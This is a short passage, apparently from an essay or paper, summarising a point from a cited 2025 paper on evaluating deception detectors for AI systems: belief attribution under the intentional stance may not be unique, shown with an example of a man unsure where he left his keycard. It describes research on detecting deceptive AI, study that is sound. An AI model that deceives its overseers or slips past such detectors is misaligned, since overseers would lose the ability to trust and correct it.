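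Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that the intentional stance need not identify a unique set of beliefs. They give the example of someone who arrives at the office and says that he left his keycard at home. He might believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or just on some flat surface. These attributions may all make the same predictions in the situations we care about, and there may be no fact about which is correct. If we asked him exactly where he left it, he might form an opinion only then.
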